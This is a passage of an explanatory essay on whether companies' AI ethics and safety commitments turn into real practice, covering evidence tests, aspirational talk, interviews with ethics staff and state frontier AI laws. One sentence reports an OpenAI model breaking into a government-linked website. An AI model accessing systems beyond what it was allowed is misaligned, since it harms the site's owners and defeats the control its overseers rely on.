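The sentence alone should therefore change an outsider's estimate about as little as published principles do. Someone might reasonably start above 25 per cent for ICICI, because a banking regulator can inspect its records. The public documents support the word and much of the policy, but they don't settle the practice or the outcome. This doesn't suggest bad faith, since one sentence in a filing has little room for test results, and the bank may have good answers that nobody has asked it to publish.

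### Problems with the test

Companies can learn which signs outsiders look for. If cancelled launches became known as proof of sincerity, some companies would stage them by proposing products they never meant to sell. Suppose the share of symbolic adopters with a documented cancellation rose from 3 to 15 per cent. Forty-five symbolic adopters and 30 substantive ones would then have a cancellation on record, so finding one would raise the chance that a company is a substantive adopter to only 40 per cent instead of 77.

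Outsiders can make symbolic adoption harder to pass off as real practice by choosing the evidence themselves. A company can prepare one impressive case but would struggle to prepare every case, so asking for the seventh review from last March is better than asking for a good example. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own measures rather than confirm the ones a company has chosen. It also helps to look for actions that remain expensive even when companies know outsiders are looking for them, such as giving up a product that customers have already ordered.

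Some of the most useful evidence would also help attackers. A bank that published the questions its filter misses would be telling fraudsters what to ask. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases a regulator would see the full report. If a company says something is secret, an outsider can still ask which independent reviewers have seen it and what they concluded. Outsiders should infer little from silence on subjects where careful companies also keep quiet, but companies rarely have a security reason to conceal who has the authority to stop a launch.

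Small organisations can't produce many of these signals. A shop with one chatbot may never have a launch to cancel. If only 3 per cent of small substantive adopters and 0.3 per cent of small symbolic ones could document a cancelled launch, finding none would lower the chance that the shop is a substantive adopter from 25 per cent to about 24.5. That change is so small that it would be unfair to hold the missing sign against the shop.

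An outsider can get cheaper evidence about such a shop. The owner can show the vendor's settings and the last few complaints, and the outsider can question the chatbot directly. Asking 50 awkward questions takes an afternoon and would expose a very bad chatbot, but one that gives bad advice 2 per cent of the time would still have a 36 per cent chance of answering all 50 without a mistake. Brundage and colleagues accept lighter audits where mistakes would do less damage, and the same reasoning should apply here. A small company whose chatbot gives medical advice should be checked more strictly than one whose chatbot recommends shoes.

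Finally, an organisation can pass most of the test and still fail to protect people. The bank, for example, could review every refund carefully while its chatbot gives customers bad advice about savings. An outsider would discover this only by asking for outcomes, and only if the bank had counted its customers' losses. Otherwise, the outsider could conclude that the bank keeps its promise about refunds, but not that its customers are any safer.

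## Can empty talk turn into real practice?

A company that uses safety vocabulary mostly for show today may have a working review process in two years, and some scholars think the empty words can help bring that about. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a gap between words and action can stimulate improvement in corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning companies' efforts on social and environmental problems. Most writers on CSR treat the gap as a fault that companies should remove.

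### Words that commit the speaker

Aspirational talk is what an organisation says about ideals that it doesn't yet live up to. In *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, Penttilä includes self-descriptions as well as goals, so the invented bank's statement that "a person reviews every refund" would count even while staff approve refunds in batches. Unlike "we intend to review every refund", that statement would also mislead customers.

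Christensen and colleagues draw on a tradition that treats speaking as a kind of action. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, whether or not she keeps it, and other people can hold her to it. At the bank, an employee who wants time to read refund requests could quote the bank's statement to her manager, who would find it awkward to reply that the bank didn't mean it. The bank might also appoint a responsible AI officer mainly for appearances and get someone who takes the job seriously. Outsiders can use the words too. A business customer, for instance, could ask to see the review records before signing a contract.

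Google's AI principles seem to have affected practice in 2018, when the company dropped its bid for the Pentagon contract. But a company can also withdraw a commitment, as Google later did with its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Some evidence from CSR suggests that managers notice the effect. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and one executive called public statements a "commitment device", according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. But people who work on CSR have a reason to believe such statements matter, and interviews can't show how often a statement led to a change that wouldn't have happened anyway.

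Repeating the words can also backfire. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, argues that managers who talk themselves into a flattering story at first attract their staff's attention and scrutiny. If the managers stick to the story regardless, tensions build and staff disengage. The article recommends "agonistic" talk, which leaves room for open disagreement. If an employee hears every year that the bank reviews each refund, but she approves them fifty at a time, she will probably stop pointing out the difference.

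### A school that began to enforce its policy

Scholars call it "recoupling" when an organisation later closes a gap between what it says and what it does. The sociologist Tim Hallett described a well-known case in 2010, after studying an urban elementary school in the United States for two years. The school had long been committed to accountability, the idea that schools should answer for their results, but this had little effect on what teachers did in class. When the school began to tie classroom work to the policy, teachers called the result "turmoil". Hallett and Emily Meanwell later wrote, in a summary quoted in Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), that the way staff dealt with one another gave a seemingly rational policy an irrational meaning.

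Recoupling can cause conflict because decoupling had suited some people. A teacher whom nobody inspects can adapt her lessons to her pupils, but she loses that freedom when the policy is enforced. Cleckner and Hallett, in *Inhabited Institutionalism*, add that an organisation may lose legitimacy if its members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere.

*The Interactional–Institutional Construction of Teachers' Emotions in Hong Kong* (Tsang, 2019) found something similar in interviews with 21 teachers at ten secondary schools. After education reforms tied their work more closely to school administration, the teachers had less autonomy, did a lot of work they considered meaningless and felt powerless to change it. Tsang found the teachers through personal contacts and referrals and interviewed them only after the reforms, so the study can't measure how much unhappier the reforms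 made them. But it suggests that Hallett's school was not just a badly run exception.

The schools are a reason for caution about the hopeful view, because recoupling can end in means-ends decoupling, where staff follow a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, and resent the extra work. But since few people fight over a rule they can ignore, some turmoil may be a sign that a policy has started to matter.

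### What AI ethics staff managed to change

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked or had recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Some had turned a loose commitment into a routine. They began by offering product teams an optional review before release, and one described "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The review later became compulsory with support from senior managers.

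At companies with such a process, a product team has to submit documents like a risk assessment and test results. Interviewees said senior leaders sometimes read these closely enough to ask whether the team had cherry-picked its data. Ethics staff could then insist on essential changes before the release and leave slower ones for a later version. This is a fairly clear case of people in new posts getting their employer to act on what it says.

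However, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than fixing them. One interviewee's team had built a fairness measure into the company's standard testing system but had difficulty getting product teams to act on the results. Another interviewee, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In a third case, ethics staff wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a new product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

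Legal requirements were the most effective argument. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a regulatory requirement can override any amount of disagreement among executives. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a change carried no near-term legal risk and would badly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some teams had moved staff from explaining how their systems work to legal compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics", which covers compliance, product quality and public-relations crises but little else.

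Publicity can matter even where no law applies. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked 16 people at 13 companies what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, and six found it useful to keep a list of other companies' failures ready. Good press was a much weaker motive. The one notable exception was an organisation that won a public award for ethics and then tried to live up to it, which is close to what Christensen and colleagues describe.

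Fear of bad press can also keep a company quiet about its work. One interviewee's employer was working on responsible AI but wouldn't say so publicly, because it expected journalists to criticise whatever it claimed. If critics attack every imperfect promise, companies may stop making promises, and employees will have nothing to quote. But this company was doing the work without having promised it publicly, so a public promise can't be essential.

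Another interviewee suggested that a management fashion might produce real practice by becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Consultants base some of their advice on what they expect to become important, which can include a subject that gets a lot of public attention. Managers who prepare for it on that advice help to make the prediction true. A loss of attention could have the opposite effect, and one interviewee already thought in 2023 that responsible AI was becoming less trendy.

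Neither study can show how often companies turn their words into practice, because both rely on people who work on or near responsible AI, and Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for successes. Ethics staff often didn't see how product teams made final decisions, so they may have over- or underestimated their own influence.

### From company frameworks to state law

California now requires the frameworks that frontier developers first wrote voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". Meta had already published a document with that title in February 2025, and Google DeepMind had a "Frontier Safety Framework". The table compares the elements that METR lists as common to company frameworks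 with what the act requires a framework to describe.

| Element of company frameworks | What California requires a framework to describe |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards on deployment | How it applies safeguards and reviews them when deciding whether to deploy |
| Protection of model weights | How it secures the weights of unreleased models |
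| Oversight of the policy | Its internal arrangements for carrying the framework out |
| A plan for updates | What leads it to revise the framework |
| Conditions for halting development or deployment | No equivalent requirement |

The law adopted most of the vocabulary, but it lets a developer comply without ever saying what would make it halt work on a model. If a developer's framework does include a promise to halt, that promise becomes enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. This is the closest thing in AI to aspirational talk that binds the speaker, because the state enforces commitments that the company wrote.

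It also gives companies a reason to choose weaker words. A developer can break a promise such as "we do not deploy", but it can hardly break a statement about procedures it "may utilize", the wording xAI used in its earlier framework. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered, though the bad publicity might cost more.

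New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's is called the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes praise for the state's lead in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". The loosest terms, such as "responsible", appear in titles and speeches, while the duties in California's law depend on narrower ones such as "thresholds" and "model weights".

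The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring outside audits, but lawyers describe those audits in different ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say that developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) also writes of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". News reports left a similar doubt about the auditors in the September accord. In Illinois, an auditor who checks only compliance could approve a developer whose framework sets its thresholds far too high. If readers expect an audit of the model and developers buy one of compliance, the word "audit" will have lost some of its meaning in the law.

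In early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower duties start the same day, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties in Illinois will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

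The three laws may affect developers across the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Law firms benefit when clients think they need advice on new rules, but the claim is plausible because a developer would find it hard to keep a general-purpose model out of three large states. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

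Voluntary talk may not have caused the laws, since legislators might have acted anyway, and perhaps more strictly. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. The law he signed a year later dropped both requirements and relied on documents that leading developers already published. The company frameworks probably made legislation easier to write, and may have made a mild version look sufficient. But Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 mainly because it targeted large models regardless of how people used them, so his veto isn't evidence that company promises defeated the bill.

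### When talk keeps practice away

Some critics think the main purpose of ethics washing is to persuade governments that they needn't regulate. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019, after serving on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, members from industry objected, and the final text called these uses "critical concerns" instead.

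Metzinger gives only one participant's account, but he describes a specific change of wording that weakened a proposal. The European Union's AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring, and the ban took effect in February 2025. So the softer wording did not prevent a red line from becoming law, although it took almost six years. The act doesn't cover AI systems used only for military purposes, so it sets no red line on weapons.

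Environmental policy offers stronger evidence that voluntary measures can reduce demand for regulation. In experiments published in 2019, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. This is worrying for AI because promises such as the White House commitments of 2023 covered most of the leading American developers. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted shortly after reading about a programme, and a scandal could change their minds.

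The record of AI since 2023 fits a weaker version of this worry. Three states passed laws even though most leading developers had already published frameworks, and Australia announced compulsory safeguards after an OpenAI model broke into a government-linked website. Voluntary promises evidently don't satisfy critics for long when something goes wrong. They may still have delayed laws by a few years or made them milder, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them.

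A symbolic measure can also become the legal standard, as Edelman argued about grievance procedures. Ahlawat and colleagues describe similar research on privacy by the legal scholar Ari Waldman. The European Union's data protection law lets a company process personal data if it has a "legitimate interest" but barely explains the term, so companies' own lawyers and compliance staff get the first chance to define it. Judges may at first only mention a company's privacy procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether it complied, and finally accept them as compliance.

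Ahlawat and colleagues expect vague AI laws to likewise defer to standards that industry proposes. California's law partly supports this expectation. It requires each developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and that industry consists largely of the companies the law regulates. This could raise standards if the most careful developers set the example. But if most developers do little, a regulator will have trouble showing that one of them should have done more.

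### What seems to decide the direction

Talk seems more likely to lead to practice under several conditions. Evidence from AI directly supports some of them, while others rest mainly on research about schools, privacy or the environment.

| Condition | Evidence from AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can delay or change a product | Compulsory reviews helped ethics staff, but product teams often had the last word | Waldman found that privacy staff without much power achieved little |
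| The law requires the practice | Interviewees found this the most effective argument, though it narrowed their work | Vague privacy laws let companies define compliance |
| Outsiders can check the claim | Weak enforcement in New York City left many hiring tools unexamined | Independent auditors in Gujarat reported pollution more truthfully |
| Critics keep up the pressure | All 16 interviewees in one study cited bad press | Modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for environmental rules |
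| Staff can disagree openly | Little, since accounts of OpenAI's dismissals conflict | A conceptual argument about CSR |

The best-supported conditions concern power and enforcement, and they would help with or without aspirational talk. There is less evidence from AI that the words themselves make a difference. That claim rests mostly on theory and interviews about CSR, plus a few cases such as Google's withdrawal and the ethics award. California's law should provide a better test because it penalizes companies for breaking their own promises. Researchers could compare successive versions of the same framework to see whether developers left their firm promises in place once breaking them became illegal.

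Any progress can also be reversed. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after the interviews, and one said the work of such teams could be "wiped out overnight". A company can close an ethics team much faster than a legislature can repeal a law, so legally required practices are more likely to survive when managers lose interest.
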